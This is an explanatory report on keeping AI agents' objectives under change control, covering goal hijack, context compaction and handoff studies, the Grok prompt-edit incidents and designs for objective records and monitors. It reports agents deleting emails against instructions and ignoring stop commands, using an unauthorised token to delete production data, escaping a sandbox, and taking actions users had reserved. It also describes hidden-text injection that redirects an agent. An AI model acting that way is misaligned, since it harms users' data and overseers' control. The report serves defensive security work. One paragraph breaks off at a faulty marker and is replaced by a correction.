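# Change control for AI agent objectives: writing, approving, signing, checking and auditing what an agent is told to pursue

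## What an agent's objective is, and what it would mean to control changes to it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by taking actions, such as editing files, sending email or making payments, whereas a chatbot only answers. A person states the goal in ordinary language, and usually that statement exists only as text in the model's prompt, alongside everything else the model reads. It seldom has a version number or a named approver. Since December 2025, some security specialists have recommended that organisations treat it more like an engineering specification for a machine part, which nobody changes without approval and which has a recorded history. Whether this would help depends a good deal on what "the goal" means, because for an agent the word covers at least four things, which can differ from one another.

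### How an agent works

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or pay an invoice, so a surrounding program gives it a list of tools (functions such as "look up a supplier" or "make a payment"). The model writes a tool call, and the program runs it, adds the result to the text and passes all of it back to the model. Anthropic's *Agent loop*, documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, describes this cycle as repeating until the task is complete.

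A model's context is the text it reads on each pass. Suppose an agent pays supplier invoices for a mid-sized company. Its context begins with a system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer places before the conversation or task. Here they describe the company's payment system and tell the agent to be courteous to suppliers. The task message follows, in which a finance manager asks the agent to pay this month's invoices. The program may also load memory files, which are notes saved from earlier sessions. As the agent works, the program adds the text of each invoice, each payment request and each reply from the bank. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains that the prompt grows with the conversation, but every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can handle in one call. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls in a single turn can exhaust it. Many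 programs then use context compaction, which replaces the long history with a shorter summary and can lose parts of the goal.

Agents also set some of their own goals as they work. *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), lists dividing a main goal into smaller tasks among an agent's ordinary planning methods. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security agency, notes that some agents also create sub-agents for particular sub-tasks. A sub-agent may then work from instructions that a model wrote and no person has read.

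In the simplest arrangement that Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes, the agent stops when Claude judges that it has finished or needs more information. Claude bases that judgement on whatever wording of the goal is in its context at the time.

### Four things called "the goal"

Suppose the finance manager wants each genuine invoice paid once, on time. This is the intended goal, and it exists only in the manager's head. The written goal is the task message, "Pay this month's approved invoices by their due date, and ask me before paying anything above €10,000." It doesn't mention duplicates, because no human clerk would need to be told not to pay the same invoice twice.

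Two hundred tool calls later, the program compacts the history into a summary that says "clear the remaining invoices by their due dates" and omits the limit. The goal in context now differs from the written goal, although nobody edited anything. Then a payment fails because an invoice lacks a purchase-order number, and the agent copies a number from another order so that the payment goes through. No version of the text included an instruction to do that. The behaviour fits a different aim, something like emptying the queue. This is the operative goal, meaning the goal the agent pursues in its behaviour, whatever anyone wrote down.

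The gap between the intended and the written goal comes mostly from missing information. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, point out that a request like "fix this bug" gives a later check too little information to decide hard cases. A request can also authorise too much. A user who tells an agent to read a file and follow its instructions has authorised whatever the file contains. They argue that even a perfect model could not resolve some of this ambiguity, because the facts that would settle it (who the user is, what risks they accept) never entered the prompt. Without those facts, a better model can at best make better guesses.

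The goal in context can differ from the written goal because of compaction or text that outsiders plant in documents the agent reads, among other causes. The gap between the goal in context and the operative goal is harder to see. A model can have the right words in its context and still act otherwise, which researchers have measured in experiments on goal drift, a gradual departure from the goal an agent was given. People infer an operative goal from actions because they can't observe it directly, and more than one goal will often fit the same actions. The invoice agent, for example, might have been emptying a queue or trying to spare a supplier a late payment.

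The research firm Forrester instead describes five layers of intent: what the agent's maker designed it to do, why the enterprise deployed it, what a given role may request, what the user is trying to accomplish, and what path the agent selects. The first four divide the intended goal according to who intends it. This distinction is useful because a manager may want a favourite supplier paid early while the company wants to hold its cash until the due date. Anyone who writes the goal down therefore has to decide whose goal it is and who has the authority to change it.

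### What change control means

Change control is a way to ensure that people alter an important document or design only deliberately and with authority. An approved version, called the baseline, stays in force until a formal change replaces it. Anyone who wants to change it writes a change request that states the alteration, the reason for it and its likely effects. Someone with the authority to decide accepts or rejects the request, and the organisation keeps both versions and the decision. Engineers have long treated this as part of configuration management, the discipline of knowing which version of everything is in use.

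Change control needs something to act on, and for an agent the obvious candidate is an objective record, a stored object, separate from the prompt, that states the agent's goal, constraints, limits and approver. If the manager's €10,000 limit were in such a record, a compacted summary could still omit it, but the program could use the record to restore the limit or check payments. Raising the limit to €50,000 would require a change request.

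Two tools from cryptography come up throughout the proposals. The first is a hash, a short string that a standard function computes from a text. Changing even one character of the text gives a different hash, and nobody has a practical way to construct another text with the same hash. Anyone who holds the hash of the approved version can therefore check later whether the text has changed by computing its hash again and comparing the two.

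A digital signature is a value that a signer computes from a text with a private key and anyone can check with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone holding the private key signed exactly this text, but not that the text is sensible or that anyone will act on it.

Of the four goals, only the written one can be fully put under change control, because a company can hash the words it places in a model's context but cannot put a version number on what a manager wants or sign what an agent will do. At most, people and programs can use the controlled record as a fixed reference for checking the other three, so its value depends heavily on how good those checks are.

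### OWASP's recommendation

The best-known statement of the idea is "Agent Goal Hijack", the first entry in OWASP's (2025) list of the ten most critical risks for agentic applications, published on 9 December 2025. In a goal hijack, an attacker redirects what an agent is trying to do. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the launch announcement by the project's leaders (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), ties the entry to EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes a variant in which an email contains hidden text. When the user asks for a summary of the thread, the agent shifts from summarising to sending earlier messages and attachments outside the company. The hidden text changes the goal in context, while the user's written goal stays the same.

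Velida's *Preventing Agent Goal Hijack in AI Agents* quotes OWASP's countermeasures word for word and applies them to a small agent that answers questions about personal fitness data. Several are general security measures, such as distrusting all incoming text and giving tools the least power they need, but others concern the agent's objective. OWASP recommends that developers lock the system prompt and spell out in it which goals come first and what the agent may do, in a form that someone can audit. Any alteration of a goal "must go through configuration management and human approval". While the agent runs, the system should validate both the user's intent and the agent's before any high-impact or goal-changing action, ask for confirmation when a proposed action departs from the original task, and pause or block on an unexpected shift. Logs should include a stable identifier for the active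 goal where feasible. Developers should also "evaluate use of" an intent capsule, a signed envelope that binds the declared goal, constraints and context to each execution cycle.

Approval of changes is a "must", while the capsule is an "emerging pattern" that developers should look into. The difference in wording is probably justified, because approval rests on decades of practice elsewhere. Bernstein's *Intent capsules*, documentation for software that runs agents on approved plans, describes one working version. That capsule contains a hash of the approved goal text but not the text itself, the classes of action the agent may take, the files it may write to, a reference to the approved cost limit and an expiry time. Most of these fields are permissions. The hash can reveal that someone swapped the goal text, but a program can't compare an action with it.

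Locking the system prompt, as OWASP asks developers to do, also doesn't protect the finance manager's instruction, which arrives in the task message and changes every month. The capsule is closer to an objective record because it binds the declared goal wherever that goal came from.

Velida's own project gives some idea of which controls take more effort. The system prompt sits in a configuration service that only administrators can edit. The program loads it once at startup, and an audit log records each change. Run-time validation and the capsule remain unbuilt because all the agent's tools are read-only, so there is no high-impact action to stop. That reason is reasonable here but would not apply to the invoice agent. LatticeFlow AI's *OWASP / Agentic Top 10*, a framework that turns the list into testable controls, shows a similar pattern. For agents built on Anthropic's managed service,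 its test of the locked-prompt control checks that prompts state goals and permitted actions explicitly, and its test of intent validation checks that high-risk actions have approval gates. It has no test for the monitoring of goal drift, and its four controls for goal hijack do not include the capsule.

### The dispute over "intent"

The argument for controlling more than permissions is that a permission check decides only whether a given identity may perform a given operation on a given resource. The invoice agent's permission to make payments covers the correct payment, the duplicate and the one with the borrowed order number alike. IETF's *Agentic JWT Protocol* (2025), a draft submitted to the internet's main standards body, makes a similar argument about OAuth 2.0, the common protocol through which an application gets permission to act for a user. OAuth assumes that the application faithfully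 represents what the user wants. An agent that invents its own workflow breaks that assumption, which the draft calls the "intent-execution separation problem". *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) would address this by turning partly specified human purposes into artifacts that people can inspect and that bind execution.

Forrester also argues that traditional controls "see actions but they miss purpose". In its example, models in an OpenAI evaluation escaped a constrained environment, reached the internet and compromised production infrastructure at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while searching for answers to a benchmark task. On Forrester's reading, the models were trying to satisfy their objective and had no aim of hacking anyone. The case supports checking actions against constraints more than it supports change control in the strict sense, because on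 this account nobody had tampered with the objective, and a signed copy would have passed every integrity check during the break-in.

Ernstberger, in *Agent Intent*, complains that the security industry uses the word "intent" for the user's goal, the agent's plan, the system prompt, the permissions, the model's reasoning trace and the behaviour a monitor expects. Some of these are policy, some are evidence, and some are guesses. Ernstberger wants systems to check something narrower, which is whether the next action is safe to allow, given facts such as the identity, the breadth of the credential, the sensitivity of the resource and the steps so far. Ernstberger has a stake in the answer, having founded a company that builds identity infrastructure for agents, as does Forrester, which sells research on securing intent.

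Supporters and critics of intent checks can both cite the incident that Ernstberger describes. An agent working on a task in a staging environment, a test copy of a live system, hit a credential problem. It searched for another credential, found a token for the hosting service Railway with broad powers, and used it to delete a production volume, which held live data. The token was valid and the service accepted the request. Supporters can say that the action was authorised but plainly did not serve the task. Critics can answer that a token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion, with no need to work out what the agent was pursuing. Limiting the token is easier and more certain where it applies, but it does not help much when the proper task needs the dangerous power, as paying invoices does.

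Industry has so far sided with the critics. Wang and colleagues examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 16 let users configure the agent's scope, 15 asked for approval at run time and 14 let users write policies. None used what they call intent anchoring, in which a model validates each action against the user's prompt. They attribute this to lessons from deployment. That may be part of the reason, but cost and novelty could also explain why no system used it. The count also concerns automated judgement of actions, not keeping an approved objective under version control. They don't think the deployed methods work well either. A single coding task can trigger dozens of approval requests, and users who click "always allow" widen an agent's scope without any mechanism to narrow it again. They trace the Replit coding agent's deletion of a production database in July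 2025 to a configuration that was too broad. Permissions and logs could therefore be enough only if people set much better permissions than most do now.

The two sides are closer than their vocabulary suggests. Ernstberger accepts that declared intent can be translated into policy, and wants any human reviewer or reviewing model to see the user's instruction along with the other evidence. Supporters, for their part, fill their records with items that ordinary code can test: the sample record in *placeholder*

 

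*(Correction: the paragraph above broke off at a faulty marker. The paragraph below replaces it.)*

The two sides agree on more than their vocabulary suggests. Ernstberger accepts that declared intent can be translated into policy, and wants any model that reviews a doubtful action to see the user's instruction along with the other evidence. Supporters fill their records with items that ordinary code can test. The sample record in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) includes a spending cap, a deadline and a list of permitted regions. Code enforces the €10,000 limit in the same way whether it counts as part of an objective or as a permission, and somebody has to approve a change to it in either case. The two sides mainly disagree about words that ordinary code can't test, such as "genuine" in "genuine invoices". A person or another model has to judge those, and critics doubt that such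 a judgement is reliable enough to serve as a security control.

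## How an objective kept only in the prompt gets lost or altered

The user's instruction is often missing or reworded by the time the agent acts, though both sides of that dispute assume it is intact. A program may have dropped it from a summary, an agent may have left it out when briefing another agent, or an employee may have rewritten it without telling anyone. Experiments from 2026 measure how often summaries and briefings lose instructions. The evidence on unreviewed edits comes mainly from a series of incidents at one company.

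### Loss by summary

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment and safety research at Meta, gave OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent, access to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to" (Windows Central, *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*). This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which, Yue wrote, the agent "lost my original instruction". It then began what she called a "speedrun" through her mail (Fortune, 2026). She reported that it kept trying to delete emails after she repeatedly told it to stop (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1542*).

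Yue made this diagnosis herself, and it explains only part of what happened. The agent also ignored the commands to stop, which were new, so compaction had probably not affected them. Yue had also tried beforehand to remove every "be proactive" instruction from the agent's files, but wasn't sure she had found them all.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, staged a similar situation in 100 sessions. Their agent ran on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. It had tools to list, read and delete emails, and an instruction not to act until the user said so. When the history passed 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), the program compacted it into a summary. The agent then received a scripted message, such as "continue", that did not authorise any action. The agent deleted no emails before compaction, but deleted some afterwards in 30 of the 100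 sessions. Only 25 of the summaries kept the instruction. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions, and in 28 of the 75 where the summary had lost the instruction.

They then inserted 15 instructions of this kind into long histories of chat, tool use and online research. They call such an instruction a side constraint, because it limits how the agent may do the task without changing the task itself, as the finance manager's €10,000 limit does. On average, the compactors kept 17% of these constraints. Wang and colleagues assembled the chat and tool-use histories from separate conversations, and a stray instruction may look less relevant there than in a real session. But retention was also low on the research histories, which were single sessions. On 126 constraints that software developers had written into real bug reports and requests, no compactor kept more than 28.6%.

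Users can do little about this by rewording the instruction. Introducing it as "an important constraint" raised retention from 24% to 38% with one of the better compactors. Shorter histories helped more. At 10,000 tokens, retention in the tool-use setting reached about 90%.

A lost instruction does harm only if the agent then does what the instruction forbade. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested how often this happens with seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini. Each session opens with a company rule, continues with harmless work and ends with a request to do something the rule forbids. Ordinary code then checks the agent's final tool call for a violation, such as an email recipient outside the company. With the full history in context, no model broke a rule. After one compaction, the models broke the rule in 30% of sessions, ranging from none for GLM-5.1 to 59% for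 DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. When Chen left the rule out from the start, the models took the forbidden action 47% of the time, so compaction undid nearly two-thirds of the rule's effect.

The missing rule, rather than the longer session, seems to cause the violations. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule when it worked from an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens. It did so 60% of the time when Chen gave it a summary without the rule, and never when Chen put the rule back into that summary. When Chen had models act on each other's summaries, GLM-5.1 broke rules in 53% of sessions using DeepSeek's summaries, compared with 7% using its own. A company that chooses a model that follows rules reliably could lose that benefit if a different model writes the summaries.

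After compaction, violations rose most, by 50 percentage points, for rules that a company invents for itself, such as a required server region. They rose by only 6 points for bans on actions that models tend to refuse anyway, such as deleting a production database. For a ban on purchases above $100, the rule in the study closest to the invoice agent's limit, the rise was 43 points. The effect also depended on where the rule was placed. Compaction did not weaken a rule in the system message, which some programs exempt from summarising. Violations rose by 50 points when the same rule came as a user instruction, as the finance manager's limit does, and by 45 when it came from memory.

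Chen held the summaries to a tight word limit and ended every session with a request to break the rule, so 30% is not an estimate of how often deployed agents misbehave. Loosening the limit from 15 words to 300 cut violations from 28% to 7%. But some off-the-shelf software did worse than Chen's set-up. With the summariser from LangMem, a memory library for agents, DeepSeek-V4 broke rules in 95% of 20 sessions and GLM-5.1 in 70%. A long job may also need several compactions, and violations reached 78% after four.

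### Loss at handoff

When one agent delegates work to another, the recipient often sees only the brief that the first agent writes. Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, studied what such briefs leave out, using the checks that a bank makes on its customers. In the simplest arrangement, one agent did everything. In another, three agents handled intake, research and decision in sequence. In the third, a lead agent, called an orchestrator, assigned work to sub-agents and received written reports from them. Li and Wang counted the facts that an agent had discovered and that mattered under the bank's policy, but that were missing from every message on the way to the agent that had to act.

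With Qwen2.5-32B, a mid-sized open model, the sequence lost 9 of 16 such facts and the orchestrator arrangement lost 22 of 26, or 85%. The single agent lost none by definition, because the measure counts only losses in messages between agents. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites the study for this rise from 0% to 85%. The figure is accurate for Qwen2.5-32B, but with gpt-4.1-mini the orchestrator arrangement lost 1 fact of 18 and the sequence lost 1 of 30. Both models are now old, and together they handled only 8 of 596 cases correctly from start to finish.

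The losses led to both missed risks and false alarms. In one group of cases, an agent found that a company had a hidden owner but left this out of its report, so nobody screened the owner. In another, an agent found that a customer only shared a name with a politically exposed person, since the birth date and nationality didn't match. Its report omitted the mismatch, and the bank's agents escalated an innocent customer.

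These agents, however, lost facts about the case rather than the rules, since Li and Wang kept the bank's full policy in the prompt throughout. A separate objective record would have changed little, because the deciding agent lacked the fact that triggered the rules. The study better supports Li and Wang's own suggestion to specify what a handoff message must contain.

*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a limit that the user sets still holds after delegation, which is closer to the finance manager's problem. Each of its 600 office tasks combines work to do with actions that the user has reserved for later approval. In one, the agents must validate pending supplier payments and prepare a batch, but issue nothing until the user approves, although they have access to the payment tool. No attacker is involved. Averaged over five models, a single agent took a reserved action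 in 0.4% of tasks and a network of equal agents in 0.7%. Hierarchies, in which supervisors brief the workers, did so in 11.7%, and in 19.8% when they had three levels. Hierarchies also completed 97% of tasks, against about 86% for the other arrangements, so companies have a good reason to use them.

Xu and colleagues attribute the violations to the loss of the user's limit, usually in the first handoff. Their figures support this only in part. In the three-level hierarchy, agents running on Qwen3.7 Plus took reserved actions in 33.5% of tasks, but the limit was weak or missing in only 1.3%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 23% and 1%. A language model judged whether the limit had survived and will have missed some losses, but hardly enough to explain the difference. Most of the agents that took reserved actions had apparently received the limit.

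GPT-5.6 Sol showed the opposite pattern. In hierarchies it lost the limit in nearly half of tasks but took reserved actions in about 1%. When Sol led and the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano did the work, the limit was lost about as often, but reserved actions rose to 24.9%. Sol's workers had presumably held back out of a general caution that Nano lacked. Xu and colleagues compare this with a July 2026 incident in which a user asked a Sol coding agent to clean up one project folder and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the deletion to full file access that the request had never authorised, so narrower permissions would also have prevented it.

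*Facts Without Rules* (2026) gives another reason to distinguish losing an instruction from breaking it. It studies briefs that pass on private facts along with markers that restrict their use. Limiting the briefs to 25 words lowered marker survival from about 0.80 to 0.57, where 1 means all markers survive, while nearly all the facts got through. But a single agent that could read every marker, with no handoff, leaked more often than the agents that worked from briefs. Vague restrictions led to leaks in 73% of cases with one model and 50% with another, while explicit restrictions led to leaks in under 15%.

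### Unreviewed edits

People also change an agent's instructions on purpose. An insider with ordinary access may only need to edit a file. An outsider tampering with messages in transit is a separate problem.

In the best-known case, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on 14 May 2025. According to xAI's statement, reproduced by VentureBeat, an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI acknowledged that someone had circumvented its existing review process for prompt changes.

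xAI said that it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could review and comment on every change. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It did not disclose the text of the change or how it had got past the reviewers. It also did not explain what had happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

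An earlier edit had a similar origin. Igor Babuschkin of xAI blamed it on an employee who had changed the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", in a since-deleted post that Willison (2025) quotes in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. The new measures did not prevent another incident within two months. On 7 July 2025, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update to code upstream of the bot altered its behaviour, and Grok posted responses containing Nazi references. xAI quoted a line from the system prompt that it held partly responsible, but Willison could not find that line in the prompt history xAI had published. The company was copying prompts to the public site by hand, so the published versions could differ from the prompt in use. Willison recommended that the site update automatically whenever a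 new prompt went live.

Only some AI developers still publish their system prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) reports that xAI continues to release Grok's prompts and that Anthropic releases those for its Claude apps, but it found none published for the leading systems of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta.

Grok's prompt describes a chatbot's general behaviour, whereas the finance manager's message sets a task. An employee could still change the invoice agent's limit just as easily, and the change would be harder to spot because a payment of €40,000 to a real supplier looks like any other. People noticed Grok's replies within a day because they were public and strange.

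### Whether putting the original text back is enough

The simplest remedy for lost text is to keep a copy and put it back. Chen calls one version constraint pinning. The program stores each rule outside the history it compacts and re-inserts the rule word for word after every compaction. Violations fell from 30% to zero across all seven models, using about 47 extra tokens. In a separate test on three models, agents with pinned rules completed 99% of permitted requests, so they had not simply become more reluctant to act.

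Wang and colleagues had less success in the inbox experiment, where repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The agent still had the same summary, which in at least one session had changed the task to deleting promotional and spam email. The agent may then have had two conflicting descriptions of its task.

A running list of constraints worked better. A small model reads each user message and copies any constraint into a registry, which the program attaches to every summary. The registry kept between 90% and 95% of constraints, and the share of compliant answers rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. The test gave the model two answers to choose from, so 54% is little better than guessing. Choosing the right answer is probably also easier than refraining from a forbidden action in the middle of a job.

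Xu and colleagues compared two places to keep the user's limits when agents delegate work. In both, a model first turns the request into a list of what the agents may use each tool for and whether they may use it now, only after the user approves, or never. A program then checks every tool call against the list, and a model helps where the scope is unclear. Under re-anchoring, the list stays outside the agents, and every check uses that original list. In the alternative, each agent passes the list on with the task and may tighten it but not loosen it.

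Re-anchoring reduced reserved actions in every model configuration and lowered task completion by 1.6 points overall. Passing the list along stopped reserved actions altogether, but the agents tightened it so much that the program blocked up to 54.5% of the calls that the work required. Re-anchoring reduced task completion only slightly partly because a script approved every request for confirmation. Real users would have to answer those requests, and would sometimes refuse or not reply.

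If the aim is only to stop an instruction from vanishing, a stored copy is mostly enough, without version numbers, signatures or an approval procedure. The pinned text and the compiled list are already very simple records of the objective. A copy also seems more useful when a program checks actions against it than when it is only put back into the prompt, since many of the agents in *MasDrift* overstepped limits they could still read. Neither use can restore an unwritten rule, such as the one against duplicate payments, because there is no text to put back or check against.

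A stored copy is less help once the instruction legitimately changes. Suppose the finance manager raises the limit to €20,000 halfway through the month. A program that restores the original text will bring back the old limit, and a registry that only appends new constraints will contain both limits. If the agent accepts changes from the conversation instead, anyone who can get text into the conversation can propose one. Chen found that a message posing as a policy update from the operator raised violations under pinning from zero to 17%. Labelling the pinned rules as impossible to override only reduced this to 10%. Chen concludes that the authority to change a rule has to come through a channel outside the text that the model reads. Handling legitimate changes is therefore the stronger reason for change control, since someone has to record who changed the limit, when and with what approval,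 and the program has to take the current figure from that record.

Pinning would not have helped with Grok either, because the program would have re-inserted the altered prompt as reliably as the approved one. xAI could have used a version history with named approvers to find out who made the change and which text to restore. But xAI had a review process in May and a public history in July, and neither controlled which prompt the bot ran. A record would prevent such an edit only if the program that runs the agent rejected any version without an approval.

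## Writing the objective as a separate record

A program can reject an unapproved objective only if it has an approved one to compare it with, and the finance manager's one-sentence message leaves out too much to serve as the approved version. Approving it would not settle what to do about changed bank details or how much money may leave the company in a week. Most organisations have no better record. Kumar and Jha (2026), in *The Missing Layer*, report that specifications for deployed AI are typically system prompts that individual engineers change ad hoc, without version control, review or sign-off. They base this on an informal reading of agent frameworks and published documents, not a structured survey.

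Among recent proposals, *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) gives the fullest drafting procedure. The procedure adapts design by contract, a software method in which programmers state what must be true before and after a piece of code runs. Song illustrates it with worked cases but reports no controlled experiment, so support for it comes from argument and older engineering practice.

### Drafting the record

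The drafter starts by collecting the request and keeping its exact wording. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* treats structured items as authoritative for automatic checks and keeps the original language in the record as evidence. If the system infers a constraint, it records the source of the inference and its confidence in it. A reader can then distinguish what the manager asked for from what the drafter added.

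The drafter also has to collect rules that the manager didn't mention. If company policy requires two signatures on any payment above €5,000, the drafter can't keep the manager's €10,000 threshold. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) proposes an order of precedence for such conflicts, in which organisational policy outranks the rules of the agent's role, which outrank the developer's configuration. A lower source may cover cases that higher ones don't, but it may not permit what they forbid.

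Next the drafter separates the goal from constraints and preferences. The agent must obey a constraint even at the expense of the goal, but it can set a preference aside. If "pay on time" were a constraint, it would clash with any weekly spending limit. McGuinness, in *Authorization Is the Other Half of Executable Intent*, calls this structuring "mission shaping" and applies it to the permissions an agent receives. Song also separates three reasons for an agent to stop. The agent should clarify when the request is ambiguous, abstain when evidence is missing, and escalate when the decision belongs to an accountable person. If the record lumps these reasons together, it is hard to tell later whether the request, the data or the risk caused the problem.

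Some items can become predicates, conditions that are either true or false of a given payment, such as "the amount is at most €5,000". AP2's *Payment Mandate*, part of a protocol for purchases by agents, already defines constraints of this kind on the payee, the amount, the total budget and repeated use. Other items have to stay as text because code can't check them. A sample message in AP2's *A2A Extension* contains the request "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size", and code can't check whether shoes are cool. The same message has separate fields for refundability and expiry, which code can check.

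A predicate also needs data. For example, a rule about recently changed bank details is useless if the supplier database overwrites old details without storing a date. Song therefore has drafters check actual records before anyone approves the contract and report each gap to the contract's owner, who can find another source, narrow the rule or tell the agent to abstain. If a lookup fails because the database doesn't respond, Song forbids the program to assume that the bank details are unchanged.

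The record then needs an owner and an approver. In Song's template, the author cannot set the status to "approved"; a review does that. Each rule has a number that nobody reuses, so an old log entry about rule 4 still refers to the same rule after later versions replace it. Kumar and Jha's sample specification for a clinical agent names a safety committee as its authority and requires sign-off from the medical director and the head of information security.

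Limits on single actions are not enough, because an agent can overspend through many small payments. Kumar and Jha's travel-booking example adds up all charges in a session and compares the sum with the user's budget. An expiry date limits the damage if nobody remembers to withdraw an objective that is no longer needed.

The last step is to confirm the draft with the person who made the request. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, argues that only the user can say whether a specification is correct. For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, "remove duplicates" could mean keeping one 2 or deleting both. The tool TiCoder looks for cases where candidate programs give different results and asks the user which result is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, this raised the share of AI-written code that they evaluated correctly from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used short programs, but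 the method suits the invoice agent. The person drafting the agent's objective could ask the manager whether it may pay €40,000 on a Sunday and another €40,000 the next day. The manager would probably find that easier to answer than a question about how to define a week.

Test cases can also expose a draft that requires too little. Lahiri describes a formal specification for finding the elements that two lists share. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", yet a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it. An objective that only sets limits has the same flaw, because a payments agent could satisfy it by paying nobody.

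### Version 1.0 for the invoice agent

After these steps the company might approve the following record. R7 in it tells the agent what to do when data is missing.

| Item | Version 1.0, supplier payments | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Owner and approver | Finance manager; finance director | Code, against the approval log |
| In force | 4 January to 31 March 2027 | Code |
| Original request | "Pay this month's approved invoices by their due date, and ask me before paying anything above €10,000." | Not tested; kept as evidence |
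| R1, goal | Pay approved supplier invoices due within 7 days. | Code |
| R2, limit | Pay at most €5,000 per invoice. | Code |
| R3, limit | Pay at most €40,000 a week, counted from Monday to Sunday. | Code |
| R4, constraint | Never pay a supplier whose bank details changed in the last 30 days. | Code |
| R5, constraint | Pay only genuine invoices, for goods or services that the company ordered and received. | Judgement |
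| R6, preference | If the weekly limit will not cover every invoice, first pay the suppliers whom a delay would hurt most. | Judgement |
| R7, when to ask | If data needed for a rule is missing, do not pay. Ask the finance manager. | Code |

The division in the last column is too clean. Code can test whether an invoice carries an approval mark, but the person who approved it may have judged badly. R5 requires a second look by a person or a model. To rely on code alone, the company can replace R5 with a rule that every invoice must match a purchase order and a delivery note. The agent would then have to set aside genuine invoices that lack one of these, such as a bill for an emergency repair.

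### Three published designs

Other designs use different fields, depending on what their makers want to check. *Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) describes an Intent Specification with four layers. The objective layer holds goals with measurable success conditions, the constraint layer lists forbidden and high-risk actions, and the policy layer holds ethical and domain rules. The verification layer sets the thresholds of cost, time or resource use at which the agent must justify itself. While the agent runs, small auditing programs compare its logged actions with the specification.

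Bernstein's intent capsule contains the goal hash and permission list described earlier. It also identifies the task, the approved plan, the programs that may execute it and the kinds of outbound communication allowed. The software compiles the capsule when a person approves the plan. The capsule has no field for a payee or a payment amount, so it could stop the invoice agent from editing files but couldn't enforce R2 or R4.

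The Intent Profile of Copty and colleagues has five parts: the agent's purpose, the tasks it may perform, the tools it may use and under what conditions, the data it may use, and its boundaries, including when it must refuse or escalate. A model extracts the profile from company policy and the agent's role description and configuration. The profile describes a standing job, and each user request is checked against it. The finance manager's monthly message would therefore have no authority of its own in this design.

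| | Intent Specification | Intent capsule | Intent Profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in words | Yes, with success conditions | No, only a hash | Yes, with success criteria |
| Permitted or forbidden actions | Forbidden and high-risk actions | Permitted classes of action | Both |
| When to involve a further check or a person | Thresholds for cost, time and resources | No field | Conditions for refusal and escalation |
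| Link to an approval | No field | Identifier of the approved plan | No field |
| Expiry | No field | Yes | No field |

Only the capsule has fields for change control, and it omits the wording of the goal. Omitting the approver matters most in the Intent Specification, because the auditing programs automatically reload an updated file. Gupta considers it an advantage that operators can change an agent's behaviour by updating the rules, without retraining the model. But an unauthorised edit would take effect just as quickly, and the auditing programs would enforce it.

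Copty and colleagues at Microsoft tested whether a structured profile helps a model recognise requests that an agent should not serve. They generated 887 interactions with 35 invented agents and had a model classify each interaction as legitimate, innocently out of scope, a deliberate attempt to use the agent for something else, or an attack. They scored the model by macro-F1, an average over the four classes that falls with both missed cases and false alarms. The model scored 45% with the raw policies and configuration, and 79% with the profile instead. For out-of-scope requests alone, the score rose from 8% to 76%, mainly because the model had mistaken such requests for legitimate ones without the profile.

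That is a large gain from reorganising information the model already had, but the model may have used the raw documents badly, since they raised the score by only two points over giving it no information about the agent. A different model wrote the profiles, so the classifier also benefited from that model's interpretation of the policies. Copty and colleagues also generated the benchmark from a grid of purposes and permitted actions that looks much like a profile. Real policies are longer and messier, and the gain on them could be smaller.

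They ran a second test on more than 10,000 completed runs from AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which simulated agents are attacked and code determines whether each attack succeeded. They measured AUROC, the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen successful attack higher than a randomly chosen other run. The profile-based monitor reached 94.9%, compared with 89.7% for one that read the raw configuration and 90.9% for AlignmentCheck, an existing monitor that compares the agent's actions with the user's request.

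AlignmentCheck did better, however, when the alarm threshold was 0.5 for every monitor. Its alarms were right 95.9% of the time, against 75.9% for the profile-based monitor, and its F1 was 93.5% against 83.8%. The monitors' scores weren't on a common scale, so a company would choose its own threshold and might get a different ranking. Still, if the user's request is trustworthy, as AgentDojo assumes, an intact copy of it may serve a monitor nearly as well as a full profile. Only 97 of the runs contained no attack, too few to show how often either monitor would interrupt ordinary work.

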